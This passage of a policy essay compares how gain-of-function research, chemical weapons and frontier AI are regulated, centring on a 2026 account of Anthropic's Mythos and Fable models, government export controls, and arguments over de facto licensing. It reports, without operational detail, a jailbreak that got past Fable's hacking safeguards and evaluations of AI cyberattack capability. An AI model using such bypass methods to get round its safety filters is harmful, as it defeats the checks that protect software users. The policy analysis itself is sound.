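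President Trump changed the test again on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a replacement policy was ready. The order defines this as research that seeks to make an agent more harmful or transmissible, or does so, and that could have significant consequences for society. Intention is easier to establish than expectation, but a researcher can produce a dangerous virus without seeking to, and a test based on results applies only after the virus exists. The order set a deadline of 120 days for the new policy, which the White House missed.

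Nobody knows whether the original forecast was right. No known pandemic has come from an experiment like Fouchier's, the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and any outbreaks the rules prevented can't be observed. Unlike the Asilomar guidelines, these rules have changed mostly in response to accidents and politics, because people are afraid to run the experiment that would test the forecast.

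### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans every toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research on protection against chemical weapons, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers new poisons without requiring anyone to predict them. The convention also has three lists, or schedules, of known agents and their ingredients, which governments use to determine what to declare and inspectors use to decide where to look.

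The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals were slow to cover Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. The treaty's scientific advisers said in 2013 that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter, and a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with it. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichoks to the list with the strictest controls, their first addition to any of the lists. The change took effect in June 2020.

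Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The laboratories found a nerve agent similar to the newly listed chemicals but not itself on the list. Using it was still illegal, as it had been to use a Novichok in Salisbury or to drop chlorine, a common industrial chemical, on Syrian towns. The general ban had covered all these cases from the start, but inspectors could not have known from it to look for an agent that nobody had declared.

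The AI equivalent of a schedule is a list of dangerous capabilities like Karnofsky's, and the equivalent of the general ban is Stoica's principle that anything illegal for a person to do is also illegal to do with AI. The treaty's combination of the two suggests that AI regulation should use both. But the quantity of a chemical is partial evidence of its purpose, since a gram of nerve agent may be for testing an antidote and a tonne is not. A frontier model provides no similar evidence, because a student and an attacker can use the same copy.

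### Controls on exporting AI models

The Biden administration tried to apply export law to AI models in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule capped exports of advanced chips to most countries and created the first American control on model weights. An exporter would have needed a licence to send many countries the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one.

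That last exemption applies the same principle as Goodman and colleagues' bottom line, because it left uncontrolled whatever anyone could already download. It would also have updated automatically, without the years of argument over MTOPS. How long a model stayed under control would have depended on how soon rivals published a comparable one. If Chinese developers trail American ones by 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, and publish their weights, the control on any one model would last about that long.

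In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it stifled innovation. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the export category for weights still exists but the Commerce Department does not enforce it. Even if enforced, the limit of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

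*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) draws the usual lesson from encryption, that export controls struggle against software people can easily copy. It adds that experts can take their knowledge of how to build frontier models to whichever country pays best. The comparison with encryption fits published and stolen weights well, since a government can't recall them, just as Phil Zimmermann couldn't recall his encryption program PGP once people had copies. It fits closed models less well, because customers of Anthropic or OpenAI receive only a model's answers. The company can therefore cut off access, as Anthropic did when the government restricted its models in June 2026.

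Cutting off access also has limits. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs, which is possible but laborious. American export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and the essay argues that they probably do not cover access to a model either.

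Some people would control the chips instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons, a scarce physical input that governments can track. This avoids the copying problem, but buyers have evaded hardware controls before. Lewis, in *H200*, recalls that buyers of fast computers got round the MTOPS limits by combining slower chips that needed no licence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes how smuggling and loopholes in the 2020s led officials to widen controls on a few chips for China into a plan for data centres worldwide. Chips are still much easier to count than copies of a file. But every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whereas more efficient training keeps reducing the number of chips that a given model needs.

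A deeper difference is that AI is general-purpose. Goodman and colleagues could compile some 600 military tasks and look up the computing speed each required, and chemists can write down the structure of a nerve agent. Nobody can list everything a frontier model might help with, and the ability to find software flaws helps people fix them as well as exploit them. Encryption is the closest precedent, since the same cipher can protect a bank transfer or a military secret. Diffie and Landau describe how officials repeatedly failed to separate civilian from military encryption and eventually based controls on the type of product and the customer.

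## How long governments take to respond: the Mythos case of 2026

Governments took about 28 years to add Novichoks to the chemical weapons lists after Vil Mirzayanov revealed their existence. Regulatory lag is the time between a danger becoming visible and an effective rule against it. In that time, officials notice the danger, decide to act, write a rule and wait for companies to comply. Whether the lag is too long depends on how fast the danger spreads. An AI capability becomes much harder to control once rival developers have it, and nearly impossible once someone publishes the weights of a model with that capability.

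Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four parts take 2, 4, 12 and 6 months, and that a capability reaches downloadable models 9 months after it first appears. The rule would then take effect after 24 months, 15 months after the capability reached downloadable models. Halving the 12 months spent writing the rule would cut the total only to 18 months. If lawmakers decided on the rule and wrote it in advance, as in an if-then commitment, the remaining parts would take 8 months, one month less than the 9 available.

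### How long laws took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The law therefore took 39 months to write, and the power to enforce these duties came 24 months after that, more than five years after the proposal.

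This total makes the EU look slower on frontier models than it was. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Counted from that release, the lag was about 44 months. The slow process had one advantage, which was that legislators could still change the law when a technology they had not foreseen arrived.

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, nearly 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, METR's time horizon grows about tenfold in 23 months and about 500-fold in the 63 months that the AI Act took.

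Presidents can act faster, but their successors can undo their orders just as quickly. President Biden signed an order on AI safety 11 months after ChatGPT appeared, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the one he rescinded.

### From the announcement to the executive order

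On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, and gave the model to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first.

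Britain's AI Security Institute then tested the model on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

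US officials noticed the danger almost immediately because Anthropic had been discussing the model with them, but they took eight weeks to decide what to do. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug".

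Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day. He said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some people also told Nextgov that several technology executives could not attend the ceremony. Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), it cut the government's early access to a model from the draft's 90 days to 30 and added the clause disclaiming any mandatory licence.

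The order gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their computer systems and to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate fixes for software flaws. It allowed 60 days for the classified hacking benchmark and for the voluntary framework under which developers would share their models. It was therefore unclear until August which models the order covered.

### The export-control order of 12 June

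Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, one week after those deadlines were set. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the following days. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both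 models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off the models for everyone. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. All four parts of the lag, from Amazon's call to the shutdown, took little more than a day.

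Restoring access took longer. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

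### How serious the bypass was

The government never published its evidence, and its account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and from unnamed officials. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and was overconfident.

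In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do that too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

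Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers no uplift. It is weaker evidence about what else the method could have extracted, since a trick that gets past a filter on an easy task might also work on a hard one, where Mythos is far ahead of other models. Anthropic answers that it sets its filters to block many harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones, and that Amazon's method got through only requests of this harmless kind. It adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

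Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have known something they did not disclose. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China could use the exploit, but cites only anonymous sources. On the public evidence, though, the bypass looks minor, and withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of users looks like an overreaction.

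The two sides had no shared scale for judging how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would presumably score low on the first measure. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work.

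### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's next model went through a similar but quieter process. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the release a green light, but a White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

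Officials roughly met their August deadline for the framework. They took companies through it on 4 August but declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, described some of its contents, citing sources. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release instead of early ones. That would do little about accidents inside a laboratory, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved models that had not yet been released.

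Leaving out open models is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of a review before release, because nobody can withdraw published weights the way Anthropic withdrew Fable. The administration may have been protecting American open-source developers from a burden that Chinese developers would ignore. That concern is reasonable, but protecting them does not reduce the danger.

In September the White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the policy and that month received 132 pages of records, which the AI critic Gary Marcus thought revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the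 order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised.

### Whether this is licensing

The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission cited the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409. But the clause provides only that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence. It doesn't forbid one under another law, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls ten days later without formally contradicting the order.

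Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on its power to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic complied, and Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, so no court ruled on whether remote use is an export.

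For those 18 days, exporting the models formally required a licence. When Lutnick lifted the requirement, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Since then the pressure has been informal. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. "De facto licensing" seems a fair name for how closed models at that level are treated, but it fits the rest of the industry poorly because the framework exempts open models and leaves out many weaker ones.

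Critics with very different politics object to it. Conner repeated his de facto licensing argument from Lawfare in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank. He worries about favouritism. For example, a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. He accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

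The free-market R Street Institute would prefer that the government not have such a power. It says the June action amounted to mandatory preclearance, which the executive order had disclaimed, and was imposed on one disfavoured company without published criteria. It also doubts that export controls can work on an online service, because an American user could forward the model's answers abroad. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that the secret framework violates the rule of law.

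People who want stronger oversight also criticized the government's response. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government approval, but calls the government's action the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after release and without any agreed test or threshold. Just Security argues that a mandatory rule would be feasible for hacking in particular, since a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. A voluntary scheme can't bind a reckless developer, or one that changes its mind.

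The government's motives were harder to judge because of its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. US allies were also affected. The European Union gained access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, saw the episode as a warning against depending on a single supplier.

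Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark's tasks secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and the tasks might help an attacker. But without revealing the tasks, the government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes, what a developer must hand over and how it can appeal. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, considers it unfair that large companies have already seen the framework and their smaller competitors have not.

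### Whether the response came in time

The table sets the government's steps beside the spread of the capability, counting from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Commerce announces new testing agreements | 28 |
| Mid-May | AISI reports GPT-5.5 completing the 32-step attack | about 36 |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 |
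| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes export controls | 66 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone | 93 |
| 4 August | Officials show companies the framework | 119 |
| About October | Chinese models reach Mythos's April level, if they trail by six months | about 180 |

The government acted within weeks of the demonstration, as Ball had predicted. But its speed depended on Anthropic's choices. No law stopped the company from selling Mythos to everyone on 7 April, and it chose to hold the model back, which gave defenders two months to patch their software. If Anthropic had published the weights that day, the capability would have spread before officials decided anything.

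Rivals came close to Mythos within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as Mythos did in AISI's first test. A newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that the stronger version, which Anthropic's partners received, was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into working attacks. Sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The government's handling of GPT-5.6 in late June suggests that officials thought OpenAI had reached Mythos's level by then, or might have.

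How soon open models match Mythos depends on the skill. The ability to find flaws was already fairly common. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos also found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. The ability to exploit flaws is rarer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that China was roughly six months behind the American frontier, and Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights. With that lag, an open model would match Mythos's April abilities around October 2026. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months extends that to as late as April 2027, and Mythos's lead over other American models could push the date later still.

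On either estimate, the June order and the August framework arrived before open models were likely to catch up. But the framework exempts open models, so it will not restrict them when they do. Its main use is to allow time for repairs, and the government was late in making them. Agencies had until 2 July to strengthen their own systems, more than three weeks after Fable went on sale. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government's national security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. The shutdown therefore gave agencies time for work they could have started much earlier.

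Governments had been warned, and some agencies had prepared. AISI had tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, partly to help governments prepare, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice for defenders. Between 2023 and 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Biden's 2023 executive order told the defence and homeland security departments to try using AI to find weaknesses in government systems, and it required developers to report hacking tests of their largest models. Trump ended that reporting duty when he rescinded the order. The US government kept testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it had no published threshold and no procedure for blocking a model.

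Forecasts underestimated how quickly AI's hacking abilities would improve. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13, so an official who followed the trend would have expected its abilities around November 2026. If strengthening government systems takes a year, that official would have started in November 2025 and been five months into the work when Anthropic announced Mythos, whereas the agencies that waited for Trump's order started in June.
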